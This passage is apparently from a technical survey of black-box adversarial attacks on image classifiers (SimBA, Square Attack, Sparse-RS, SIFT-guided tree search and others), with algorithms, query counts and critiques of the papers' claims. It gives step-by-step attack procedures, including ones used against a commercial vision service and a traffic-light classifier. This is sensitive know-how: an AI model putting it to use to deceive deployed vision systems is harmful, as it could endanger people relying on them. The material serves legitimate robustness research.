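Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ran RandAdv on 1,000 test images from each of several small-image datasets, with half as many trials as the image had pixels. They counted only images that the network originally classified correctly. In CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 photographs of ten kinds of object, almost 80% of the sampled pixels were critical when *p* was 100. The share was lower for MNIST, where most pixels are background, and for STL-10, where each pixel probably has less influence because the images are 96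 by 96. On ImageNet, they changed 50 random pixels at a time, about 0.1% of the image, and allowed 5,000 trials per image.

These results are less alarming than they sound because normalised values usually lie within a few units of zero, so a value of 100 corresponds to no colour that an image file can store. An error on such an input does not count against the classifier's robust accuracy. Some single-pixel errors did occur at *p* = 1, where the classifier labelled a car as a truck and a cat as a dog. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledge that larger changes can leave the valid range, and they designed a second algorithm to avoid this.

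### LocSearchAdv, round by round

The second algorithm, LocSearchAdv, is a greedy search, meaning that it makes whichever changes look best at the moment without planning ahead. It needs the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. With the settings from the experiments, it works like this:

1. Choose 10% of the pixel positions at random as candidates.
2. For each candidate, copy the current image, replace that one pixel as RandAdv does, submit the copy and record the probability of the correct class.
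3. Select the five pixels whose replacement lowered this probability most.
4. In the current image, multiply the colour values of those five pixels by 1.5.
5. Submit the result, and stop if the label is wrong.
6. Otherwise, take the pixels in a square of side 10 around each of the five as the new candidates, and return to step 2.

If the search has not succeeded after 150 rounds, it stops, having changed at most 750 pixels. Once it changes a pixel, it leaves that pixel alone for the next 30 rounds. It raises *p* when the test changes barely affect the probability and lowers *p* when the probability falls below about 0.3.

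Step 4 keeps the image valid by wrapping out-of-range values around to the other end of the range. If values run from −1 to 1, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.75, but 0.8 becomes 1.2 and wraps to −0.8, so a bright pixel turns dark. Five changes per round can therefore have a large effect.

Step 3 follows the explanation in the text. The printed algorithm instead sorts the copies by descending probability of the correct class and takes the first five, which are the least useful. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2017), the workshop version, has the same ordering. The attack is unlikely to have worked as well as it did with this ordering, so the mistake is probably in the listing and not in the code. Anyone implementing the listing should sort in ascending order.

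LocSearchAdv also has no acceptance rule, unlike random search. In each round, it tests each pixel alone with one value, then changes five pixels together to other values. It keeps these changes without checking whether the new image is better than the previous one.

A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, so the first round tests about 102 of them. Each later round tests at most 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 pixels, fewer if the squares overlap. (The formula for the squares includes both end points, which would make them 11 pixels wide and raise the limit to 605.) Each round also uses one query to check the label. In the worst case, 150 rounds take nearly 75,000 queries.

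Typical cases need far fewer queries. On one CIFAR-10 network, the successful images had 3.75% of their pixels changed, or about 38, which takes about eight rounds and at most about 3,600 queries. That is still not a large saving for an image this small, since changing each of its 3,072 values once would give the full gradient in 3,073 queries. The workshop version claims that the number of changed pixels bounds the average number of queries, but this cannot be right, because the first round alone tests 102 pixels.

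### An early comparison with FGSM

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared LocSearchAdv with the white-box attack FGSM. The table shows the share of test images that each network mislabelled, including those it got wrong before the attack. Some of the networks used batch normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values in a steady range.

| Dataset and network | Unaltered images | LocSearchAdv | FGSM |
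|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network, batch normalisation | 11.65% | 97.63% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, batch normalisation | 11.62% | 97.51% | 11.62% |
| MNIST, VGG, batch normalisation | 0.44% | 93.48% | 0.44% |
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 16.54% | 97.89% | 93.67% |
| STL-10, Network-in-Network | 35.47% | 52.65% | 87.16% |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.27% | 93.59% | 85.51% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 46.40% | 72.07% | 85.05% |

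LocSearchAdv did better than FGSM in most of the comparisons, but FGSM did clearly better on VGG-19 and on the STL-10 networks without batch normalisation. VGG-19 mislabelled 46.40% of the images before they were altered. Assuming those images stayed mislabelled, LocSearchAdv caused errors in about 48% of the rest and FGSM in about 72%, a wider gap than in the overall error rates.

The comparison is weak evidence about whether black-box attacks can beat white-box ones, because FGSM takes a single step and so represents gradient-based attacks poorly. The two attacks also had different budgets. On the small images, FGSM changed every input value by 0.2. On the first CIFAR-10 network in the table, LocSearchAdv changed the values by only 0.04 on average, but it did so by changing 3.75% of the pixels by about 1.07 on average. Its changes were smaller in L0 and L1 and much larger in L∞. A tester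 with an L∞ budget of 0.2 would have rejected most of them.

FGSM caused no additional errors on the VGG networks with batch normalisation on any of the four datasets. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest that batch normalisation makes networks somewhat more resistant, but LocSearchAdv's results show that these networks were not robust. Even a change of 0.2 in random directions would normally cause a few errors among thousands of images, so the gradients were probably either useless or computed incorrectly.

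The 2016 experiments showed that a search with access to one probability could make a network misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly. For the CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation, LocSearchAdv removed the correct label from first place in 97.89% of images and from the top four in 60.00%. The pixels it changed partly overlapped with those the gradient marks as salient, as a later section discusses.

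### SimBA

The random search in the opening example is close to SimBA, which *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a baseline that takes fewer than 20 lines of code. SimBA has a list of directions in which it can change the image, all perpendicular to one another and of length one. At each step, it randomly picks a direction it hasn't used and adds a small multiple of it to the image. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting the same multiple instead, and if neither helps, it leaves the image as it was and moves on to another direction.

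The simplest list has one direction for each number in the image, so each step changes one colour of one pixel. Another list uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of brightness to fine ripples. Each step then adds or subtracts one wave across the whole image. Guo and colleagues start with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. On ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a random wave lowered the probability of the correct class in 98% of cases, compared with 73% for a random pixel value.

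Because the directions are perpendicular, the total change after *T* accepted steps of size *s* has an L2 norm of *s*√*T*, by Pythagoras' theorem. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 100 steps give an L2 distance of 2, and 400 steps give 4. A larger step size reduces the number of queries but reaches the distance limit in fewer steps.

Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of 1,000 images, with an average of 1,665 queries and an average L2 distance of 3.98. The median was 944 queries, since a few difficult images raised the average. The DCT version succeeded on 97.8% of images, with a median of 582 queries and an average of 1,283 (the paper's text gives 1,232). Bandits-TD, the best earlier score-based attack in the comparison, succeeded on 80.5% of images and used 5,251 queries on average.

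Guo and colleagues also tried SimBA on Google's Cloud Vision service, which returns a list of labels with probabilities. They counted an attack as successful when the three highest-ranked labels disappeared from the top of the list. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries, which would have cost $7.50 per image at the price they quote. In one case, the service labelled a picture of camera equipment as a gun.

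### How Square Attack works

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed a random search around the way convolutional networks process images. The attack minimises the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes. This loss is the margin from the first section with its sign reversed, so the classifier errs when it becomes negative. For a budget of ε in L∞, the search goes as follows:

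1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each of the three colours up or down by ε at random.
2. Take the side length of a square from a fixed schedule and choose a random position for it.
3. Choose up or down at random for each colour, and set every pixel in the square to ε above or below its original value in that colour.
4. Submit the new image. Keep the square if the loss is lower than the best so far, and otherwise discard it.
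5. Return to step 2 until the classifier errs or the queries run out.

Suppose a pixel's original red value is 0.50 and ε is 0.05. The stripes change it to 0.45 or 0.55. Each square that covers the pixel adds or subtracts 0.10, and the attack then clips the result to the range 0.45 to 0.55, so the value either stays the same or moves to the other end of the range. Unless clipping at black or white reduces the change, every value in every image that the attack submits differs from its original by exactly ε. Successful L∞ changes in earlier attacks usually had this form, so Square Attack does not use queries to test smaller changes.

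The schedule starts with large squares and shrinks them as the search goes on. In the ImageNet experiments, the first square covered 5% of the image. The side is the whole number closest to √(*share* × *w*²), where *w* is the width of the image. For a 224-pixel image, √(0.05 × 224²) is about 50. Halving the share reduces the side to 35 and not to 25, because the share measures area. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the schedule looks like this:

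| From iteration | Share of the image | Side of the square (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

A later square can overwrite an earlier one, but SimBA's steps are perpendicular to each other, so a later step cannot undo an earlier one. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this makes SimBA's success rate level off. With a step size of 0.2 and an L2 budget of 5, SimBA uses up the budget after 625 accepted steps.

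### Why squares, and why one sign per colour

A filter in a convolutional network responds most strongly to a change that covers every pixel in its window. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, the filter fits entirely inside the changed area in the most positions when that area is as close as possible to a square. For example, with 36 changed pixels, a 3×3 filter has 16 such positions in a 6×6 square, 14 in a 4×9 rectangle, 10 in a 3×12 rectangle and none in a 2×18 rectangle.

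Using the same sign throughout the square helps because the gradients of image classifiers tend to be similar across neighbouring pixels. If the gradient is constant over a square of side *h*, a uniform change has an effect proportional to *h*². If each pixel gets its own random sign, most of the effects cancel and the total is only about proportional to *h*. For a square of side 50, the uniform change has about 50 times the effect.

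Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. Every version started from stripes and eventually found an error for every image.

| Shape of each change | Signs | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | One per pixel and colour | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and colour | 153 | 15 |
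| Rectangle | One per colour | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | 73 | 11 |

The shape matters most, and squares work modestly better than rectangles. The stripes also help. When the search started from random noise instead, it needed a mean of 91 queries and a median of 26.

### What the convergence result covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a convergence result for random search in general. It applies to a smooth function *g* whose gradient changes at a rate of at most *L*, and it requires three things of the random updates δ. They must average to zero. With a step size of γ, their expected squared length must be at most *A*γ². And for every direction *v*, the expected size of the overlap between δ and *v*, |⟨δ, *v*⟩|, must be at least *B*γ‖*v*‖, where *A* and *B* are positive constants. If the search runs for *T* iterations with a step size of γ/√*T*, then

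min E‖∇g(xₜ)‖₂ ≤ (2 / (γB√T)) · (g(x₀) − E[g(x₍T₊₁₎)] + γ²AL/2)

where E stands for the expected value and the minimum runs over the iterations. The bound shrinks with √*T*, so four times as many iterations halve it. In the long run the search reaches points where the gradient is close to zero.

At such a point, small changes no longer help, but the classifier may still be right, so the point need not be an adversarial example. The proof also leaves out the perturbation budget and assumes a smooth function. The smoothness assumption excludes networks built from the common ReLU unit, whose output has a kink at zero.

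Square Attack's own L∞ updates fail the third requirement. Suppose the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, like a chequerboard. A uniform square two pixels wide covers two of each, so their effects cancel wherever the square lies. The overlap is always zero, so there is no positive *B*. (The paper prints the sign of each entry as (−1)^(kl), but the cancellation requires (−1)^(k+l).) A version that chooses each pixel's sign independently meets the requirement but needed 153 queries on average, compared with 73 for the standard attack. The standard attack works in practice because real gradients rarely look like a chequerboard, but this is not guaranteed.

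### Query counts on undefended networks

The next table gives Square Attack's results on three ImageNet networks with no defence against adversarial examples, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a budget of 0.05, at which the changes are visible, and also tried 4/255, at which people would hardly notice them.

| Network | Budget | Average queries | Median queries | Failures |
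|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.05 | 197 | 24 | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 73 | 11 | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 0.05 | 31 | 1 | 0.0% |
| Inception v3 | 4/255 | 1,013 | 391 | 5.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 652 | 213 | 0.3% |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 4/255 | 424 | 115 | 0.5% |

A median of 1 means that the random stripes alone made VGG-16 misclassify at least half of the images. At the larger budget, SignHunter, the closest rival by average queries, needed an average of 471, 129 and 95 queries on the three networks. The budget matters at least as much as the choice of network, since reducing it to about a third multiplied the average number of queries by five on Inception v3 and by nearly fourteen on VGG-16.

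Average query counts include only successful attacks, so a weaker attack can seem to need fewer queries. For L2 budgets, Square Attack uses a different update that takes some of the change from one window of the image and concentrates it in another. On Inception v3 with an L2 budget of 5, this version needed 1,100 queries on average, while the DCT version of SimBA needed 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many hard images that SimBA's did not. When Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only images on which all the attacks succeeded, the averages were 352 for Square Attack and 647 for SimBA.

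Forcing a particular wrong label takes far more queries than causing any misclassification. Square Attack's L∞ version reached its target label for every image on Inception v3, but needed 4,584 queries on average. For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with one that involves all the classes. They suspected that under the margin loss, the highest-scoring class other than the target kept changing, so successive squares counteracted each other.

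### Few pixels, patches and frames

RandAdv changed 50 pixels at a time on ImageNet but could give them impossible colours. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) showed that a random search can do the same with valid colours. Their attack begins with *k* random pixels and sets each of their colour values to 0 or 1. In each iteration, it restores some of these pixels, picks the same number of new ones and gives them random colours. It keeps the exchange if the loss falls. It exchanges fewer pixels over time, just as Square Attack uses smaller squares.

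By changing 150 pixels, Sparse-RS made VGG-16 misclassify every image that the network had originally classified correctly, using 171 queries on average and a median of 25. With 50 pixels and up to 10,000 queries, it raised the error rate to 98.2% on VGG-16 and 95.8% on ResNet-50, including the networks' original mistakes. The best white-box attack that Croce and colleagues tried under the same limit, a version of PGD for few-pixel changes, reached error rates of 87.0% and 81.2%.

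A gradient is less helpful here because the attack has to choose which pixels to change. There are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 pixels from 50,176, and moving smoothly from one choice to another would change more than 50 pixels along the way. Random search avoids this problem because it only tries changes within the 50-pixel limit.

The same framework covers changes confined to a fixed shape. A patch is a small block of arbitrary colours, and the search can vary both its position and its contents. A frame is a border around the picture, so only its colours can change. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, Croce and colleagues report very high success rates with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, which cover 0.8% of the image, and with frames two pixels wide, which cover 3.5%. Both are plainly visible, so these tests measure robustness to misleading content in a small part of the picture, such as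 a sticker someone might put on a road sign, rather than to changes nobody would notice.

### Learning the search distribution

Square Attack halves its squares on a schedule chosen by hand. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, trained two small neural networks to choose each square's size and colour during the attack, and left its position random. One network sets the size based on how many queries the attack has made and how often recent squares lowered the loss. The other chooses whether to raise or lower each of the three colours, based on how well each of the eight possible combinations has worked so far.

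Training the two controllers required gradients from only one network, which Yatsura and colleagues had built for CIFAR-10. They ran Square Attack on it for 1,000 queries per image and adjusted the controllers so that each proposed square would improve the attack as much as possible. The controllers could then guide attacks on other classifiers using only scores.

On 16 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the learned version, Meta Square Attack, reduced robust accuracy more than the better of two hand-made schedules did. The average difference shrank as the number of queries grew, from 4.29 percentage points with 500 queries to 3.87 with 1,000, 1.63 with 2,500 and 0.38 with 5,000.

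The controllers also helped on ImageNet networks without defences, although they had not been trained on ImageNet. With 500 queries and a budget of 0.05, the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 was 8.8% under Square Attack and 2.9% under the learned version. The gain was larger for targeted attacks. After 5,000 queries, Square Attack had failed to produce the target label on 34.4% of all images, compared with 12.1% for the learned version. On Inception v3, however, Square Attack did slightly better in the untargeted test with 2,500 or more queries.

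Yatsura and colleagues found that the size controller keeps the squares large for longer when they often succeed, which seems sensible because coarse changes are still helping. On one network, the colour controller favoured squares that raised all three colours or lowered all three. It chose each of these combinations about 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% under a uniform choice.

### When the search finds nothing

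A random search that finds no critical pixel still supports a statistical claim, because its trials are independent. If RandAdv makes 512 trials on a 32 by 32 image and finds none, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of the pixels are critical for that kind of change, so the image could still have up to five critical pixels.

The queries in an unsuccessful random search can't be treated as independent draws from the images within the perturbation budget, even if there are 10,000 of them, because each proposal depends on which earlier ones the search accepted. The search may also have stopped too early. In experiments by Yatsura and colleagues, Square Attack reduced the robust accuracy of undefended Inception v3 to 16.6% with 500 queries, 6.1% with 1,000, 2.3% with 2,500 and 1.0% with 5,000. A tester who stopped at 500 queries would have counted at least 15.6%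 of the images as robust even though they had adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.

More queries do not help if the search is stuck. Suppose two changes each lower the margin slightly but together raise it enough to cause an error. A search that proposes them one at a time always rejects both. Square Attack can solve some of these cases with a square that covers both places, but not if the two changes need opposite signs. Rounded scores cause a similar problem. If a service reports a probability of 1.00 both before and after a useful change, the search discards the change because the score did not improve.

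Restarting from a new random image makes the runs independent again. If 50 runs all fail on the same image, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that one more run would have less than about a 6% chance of succeeding. The bound applies only to that attack with that number of queries. It may be what an operator wants to know about a likely attacker, but it does not rule out adversarial examples that the attack is unlikely to reach.

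A search can miss adversarial examples because of the limits on the changes it can propose. In targeted attacks, the DCT version of SimBA, which concentrated on low frequencies, still failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

Croce and colleagues found a larger gap on ABS, a classifier for MNIST digits that appeared robust to changes of up to 12 pixels. Calculating its gradients required too much computation, so its inventors had tested it with their own black-box search, which gave an error rate of 31%. Sparse-RS raised this to 55% on 100 images. Both searches used only the classifier's outputs, so the difference came from how they chose which changes to try.

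## Searching regions chosen from the image beforehand

A random search starts without information about which parts of the image to change and uses the classifier's scores to find them. Some tests choose promising regions before the first query, based on the image itself or on another network's response to it. They then concentrate their changes on those regions, such as the lamp of a traffic light or the dog in the foreground.

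Searching only a chosen region can save queries for two reasons. The classifier may depend more on that region than on the rest of the image, so each change there has a larger effect. The region also has fewer pixels than the whole image, which shortens some searches regardless of where the region is.

A variant of the 784-pixel linear classifier separates the two reasons. Suppose the 196 pixels in the central quarter have weights of +3*m* or −3*m*, and the other 588 have weights of +*m*/3 or −*m*/3. The total again starts at 392ε*m*, and the worst change still lowers it by 784ε*m*. A random search over the whole image lowers the total by ε*m* per pixel on average and needs about 590 queries, as before. A search confined to the centre lowers it by 3ε*m* per pixel and needs 131 pixels, or about 197 queries. A search confined to 196 pixels outside the centre can lower the total by at most 65ε*m*,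 so it never causes an error. In this example, searching a smaller area helps only if the classifier depends heavily on that area.

Restricting a search through combinations of ten pixels to a quarter of the image makes it about a million times smaller. There are about 784¹⁰ ordered ways to choose the pixels from the whole image and about 196¹⁰ ways to choose them from a quarter of it. The reduction is the same for any quarter, but the smaller search is useful only if changing pixels in that quarter can produce an adversarial example.

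### From SIFT keypoints to a map of likely pixels

In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) choose regions with the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), an older computer-vision method that finds distinctive points in an image without a neural network. SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts successive versions from each other. It then looks for points in the resulting difference images that are lighter or darker than all their neighbours, both in the same difference image and in the adjacent ones. To find larger details, it halves the size of the image and repeats the process.

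Each SIFT keypoint has a position, a size and a response strength, which reflects how persistently the point appears across scales. SIFT finds much the same keypoints in a moved, rotated or rescaled copy of the image.

Wicker and colleagues turn the keypoints into a probability for every pixel. Each keypoint gets a bell-shaped distribution centred on its position, with its size *s* as the standard deviation. Its weight φ is its response strength *r* divided by the sum of all the response strengths. The probability of choosing the pixel at (*x*, *y*) is then proportional to

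Σᵢ φᵢ · (1 / 2πsᵢ²) · exp(−((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)²) / 2sᵢ²)

This is a Gaussian mixture. The paper prints a product in place of the sum, but it describes sampling a keypoint first and then a pixel near it, which corresponds to a sum. Suppose an image has two keypoints far apart, one with strength 3 and size 2, the other with strength 1 and size 8. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The pixel at the centre of the first is 48 times as likely to be sampled as the pixel at the centre of the second, because the first keypoint is stronger and its probability covers a smaller area. Every pixel has a nonzero probability, so the search can in principle reach the whole image.

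The map depends only on the image, so it is the same for every classifier. Wicker and colleagues chose SIFT as a stand-in for human perception, but they acknowledge that a network may not detect the same features. Their search therefore revises the weights as it runs.

### The search as a game

The test has to decide where to change the image and how. Wicker and colleagues assign these decisions to two players who take turns:

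1. Player I chooses a keypoint.
2. Player II chooses one or more pixels around it and raises or lowers their values by a fixed step τ.
3. The tester submits the new image. The game ends if the classifier gives the wrong label that the tester wants, or if the image is now further than *d* from the original. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

The reward is 1 divided by the distance from the original image. If the distance is the number of changed values, an error after 5 changes gives a reward of 0.2 and an error after 20 gives 0.05. Player II can cooperate with Player I, work against it or move at random. In the experiments the players cooperate, so they act as one tester making both decisions. Each move sets the values of a single pixel to the highest or lowest possible.

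To find good sequences of moves, the test uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games. The original image is the root of a tree, and its children are the images one move away. Each round has four parts:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, go down the tree by choosing the child with the highest value of r̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ). Here r̄ⱼ is the child's average reward so far, nⱼ is the number of visits to it, and *n* is the number of visits to its parent.
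2. **Expansion.** On reaching an image that the search has not yet explored, add its children to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** From each new child, play random moves drawn from the SIFT map until the game ends.
4. **Backpropagation.** Add the reward to the record of every image on the path back to the root.

After a set time, the search makes the move with the best average reward and continues from there. The formula in the first part balances moves that have done well against moves with few trials. For example, after 20 visits to the parent, a keypoint with 15 visits and an average reward of 0.10 scores 0.73, while one with 5 visits and an average of 0.08 scores 1.17, so the search tries the second. With rewards this small, the square root determines most of the early choices, and it takes many rounds for a good keypoint to get many more visits than a poor one.

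### What the theorems guarantee

The first guarantee concerns a grid of images that differ from the original by a whole multiple of τ in every value. Once a cooperative search has explored the entire tree, it returns the closest adversarial example on the grid. If τ is 1/255 and the original is an ordinary image file, the grid contains every image that such a file can store, so a complete search would give the exact robustness radius for real files.

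Wicker and colleagues also want to rule out adversarial examples between grid points, so they assume that the network is Lipschitz, meaning that its confidence in a class changes by at most a constant ħ per unit of L1 distance. They write ℓ for the smallest difference in confidence that can accompany a change of label. Changing the label therefore requires moving at least ℓ/ħ. If the grid step τ is at most twice this distance, a correct label at a grid point should guarantee correct labels halfway to the next one. Their theorem is that if the complete search finds no adversarial example within *d*, there is none within *d* between grid points either.

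This argument has two gaps. First, two images on opposite sides of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close together, with almost equal confidences. The smallest difference in confidence over all such pairs is therefore zero, which leaves no positive τ. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, which gives a positive number but no guarantee. Second, an image between grid points can be half a step from the nearest grid point in every value. For a digit with 784 pixels, that is an L1 distance of 392τ, far more than the τ/2 that the theorem covers.

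Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, replaced both quantities. Instead of ℓ, they use the gap *g* at each grid point between the confidence in its label and the confidence in the runner-up. Instead of τ, they use the diagonal of a grid cell, which for an image of *n* values and the norm Lₖ is d(k, τ) = (nτᵏ)^(1/k). The condition becomes

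d(k, τ) ≤ 2g / max(ħ₁ + ħ₂)

where ħ₁ is the Lipschitz constant for the label, ħ₂ is the constant for another class, and the maximum runs over the other classes. The condition has to hold at every grid point within *d*.

In L1 the diagonal is *n*τ, so the step for a 784-pixel digit has to be 784 times smaller than if the diagonal were τ. If *g* is 0.8 and the two constants add up to 4, τ can be at most about 0.0005, which is finer than the 1/255 step between pixel values in an image file.

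Even this condition cannot hold in L1 or L2 if the neighbourhood contains an adversarial example on the grid. Somewhere between the original image and that example, two neighbouring grid points have different labels. They are only τ apart, which is less than the half-diagonal within which a correct label is supposed to guarantee that all other points are labelled correctly. The theorem can therefore certify a distance smaller than the distance to the nearest error, but it cannot show how much farther away an adversarial example already found is than the nearest one.

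### Too many moves to explore

The guarantees require a complete search, which is impossible for ordinary images. If there are *n* values to change and a game lasts up to *h* moves, the tree has roughly *n*ʰ nodes. Wicker and colleagues estimate about 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about 50,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁷⁰, for ImageNet. Some of these nodes are duplicates, since changing pixel A and then pixel B gives the same image as changing B first. But even ignoring order, there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 values out of 1,000.

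In practice, the search stops at a time limit or when the best result has not improved for a set number of rounds, such as 10 or 20. Stopping this way does not show that the result is optimal. On two MNIST digits, the search settled within 50 rounds on two-pixel changes, which Wicker and colleagues confirmed were optimal. On VGG-16, it settled on 113 to 287 changed pixels for the four ImageNet pictures they show. Sparse-RS, the few-pixel random search described above, later needed no more than 50 pixels for most images on a network of the same type. The flat curves on ImageNet therefore probably mean that the search had stalled before finding the minimum.

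### Bounds from both sides

A search that stops early still gives an upper bound on the robustness radius, like any other attack. Wu and colleagues added a second search for a lower bound. It uses A*, a standard shortest-path method, and keeps a list of the images it has reached. It scores each image by its distance from the original plus the shortest further distance at which an error is possible, which is *g* divided by max(ħ₁ + ħ₂), and then expands the image with the lowest score. Once it has explored every image up to a certain depth without finding an error, the distance at that depth is a lower bound for the grid. Applying the same formula to the original image alone gives a lower bound on the radius with a single query.

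The two bounds approach each other slowly as the searches run. For one MNIST digit, a "4", the upper bound fell to an L2 distance of 2.84 and the lower bound rose to 0.012. The true radius could be anywhere between them, and the upper bound was still more than 200 times the lower. A round of the tree search typically took minutes, and a round of A* took from minutes to hours as the tree grew.

The lower bound also requires a Lipschitz constant at least as large as the true one, which a tester who sees only outputs cannot guarantee. The tester can measure how fast the scores change between the submitted images, but they may change faster elsewhere. Wu and colleagues point to several methods for computing such a constant, some of which require the network's architecture and parameters. A black-box tester can therefore use only the upper bound.

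The game can also measure the robustness of individual regions. In this version, Player I tries to prevent an error by choosing the region where Player II must make its changes. Wu and colleagues divided a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship into ten regions, ranked by how strongly the classifier responded to changes in each pixel. The highest-ranked regions roughly followed the outline of the ship. In each of the top three, changing a single value was enough to cause an error. After three rounds, the search had found errors in all ten regions within an L2 distance of 1.75.

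### The comparison with white-box attacks

Wicker and colleagues compared their search with two white-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, measuring the average L0 distance of the adversarial examples over 1,000 images. They gave their own search one minute per image and took the figures for the white-box attacks from Carlini and Wagner's paper. Wu and colleagues later ran all the attacks themselves on the same networks, using the first 1,000 test images and counting only those that the network originally classified correctly. The table gives both sets of averages. DeepGame, Wu and colleagues' own tool, chose its regions in this comparison by the classifier's sensitivity and searched them with a faster form of A* that gives no lower bound.

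| Attack | MNIST, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 2017 | MNIST, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT-guided search | 14.1 | 9 | 27.96 | 9.19 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.07 | 3.52 |
| JSMA (two versions in 2017) | 17 and 20 | 25 and 20 | 33.86 | 19.61 |
| DeepGame | – | – | 6.11 | 2.86 |

In 2017, the SIFT-guided search changed fewer values than JSMA. On MNIST, where each pixel has only one value, it changed clearly more than Carlini and Wagner's attack. The CIFAR-10 figures don't show which of these two attacks made smaller changes, because Carlini and Wagner's figure counts pixels and the others count single colour values. As Wicker and colleagues note, 5.8 pixels could mean anything from 5.8 to 17.4 changed values.

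Wu and colleagues compared the attacks by the number of pixels changed. The SIFT-guided search again changed fewer pixels than JSMA, but it changed about four times as many as Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST and 2.6 times as many on CIFAR-10. Its MNIST average was twice as high as in 2017, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on the network and the settings.

The speed advantage did not last either. Wicker and colleagues had stated that JSMA needed several minutes per image and Carlini and Wagner's attack ten times as long. In the later experiments on MNIST, JSMA took 3.16 seconds, the SIFT-guided search 12.37 and Carlini and Wagner's attack 17.06. On CIFAR-10, the SIFT-guided search was the slowest of the three. These results date from an early stage of black-box testing, when it was notable that a search without gradients could compete. Both papers report the search's running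 time in seconds, which leaves open how many queries it needs.

### Traffic lights

Wicker and colleagues also tested a network that had won a public competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures. It labels each picture as green light, red light or no light, and was right more than 90% of the time. Each input image has 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, or 37,632 values. On 1,000 images, the search changed the label by altering an average of 4.85 of these values and took about 0.3 seconds per image.

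They then searched for changes that would make the network label an image "green". They left out images that already had this label, and the search succeeded on all of the remaining 500, changing 3.23 values on average. Each move can change all three colour values of a pixel, so one pixel was probably enough for most images. In one example, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light as green with 90% confidence.

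Robust accuracy against such changes was very low, and doubts about SIFT do not affect that result. But the 500 images included those that the network had labelled as showing no light, so not every success turned a red light green. The changed pixels also took extreme values, so the changes were among the largest possible in L∞, even though few pixels were changed.

The test does not show that the keypoints helped. If one pixel is enough, a search that picks pixels at random might also find it quickly, and Wicker and colleagues did not compare the two. They state that their tree search would learn which parts of the image matter even from a random starting map, but more slowly. They do not report how much more slowly, which would measure the benefit of using SIFT.

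In a further experiment, they printed an altered photograph of a traffic light and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO, a network that finds and names objects in a scene, still mislabelled the light. They attribute this to SIFT's ability to find the same keypoints at different angles and scales. That does not follow, because SIFT only determines which parts of the image to search, and the search does not favour images that mislead the network from other viewpoints.

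### Saliency Attack

Later region-guided searches often select whole objects instead of keypoints. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate neural network to mark the most eye-catching object in a picture. The network gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1, and the attack may change only pixels that score at least 0.1. Choosing the region requires no queries because the network runs independently of the tested classifier.

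Within the region, the attack looks for the smallest areas that are worth changing:

1. Divide the image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and keep those that overlap the region.
2. For each block, try raising its pixels in the region by ε and lowering them by ε, and record the effect on the margin.
3. Take the most effective block. If it improves on the best result so far, keep the change and divide the block into smaller ones.
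4. Reverse the change in each smaller block separately, and continue with the one that helps most.
5. When no smaller block helps, or the blocks have shrunk to single pixels, go back up a level and try the next-best block.

If this does not cause an error, the attack starts again with smaller initial blocks. It subdivides the blocks because an important region often contains smaller parts that matter more than the rest of it. In a picture of a dog, the face may matter more than the body, and the eyes and ears more than the rest of the face.

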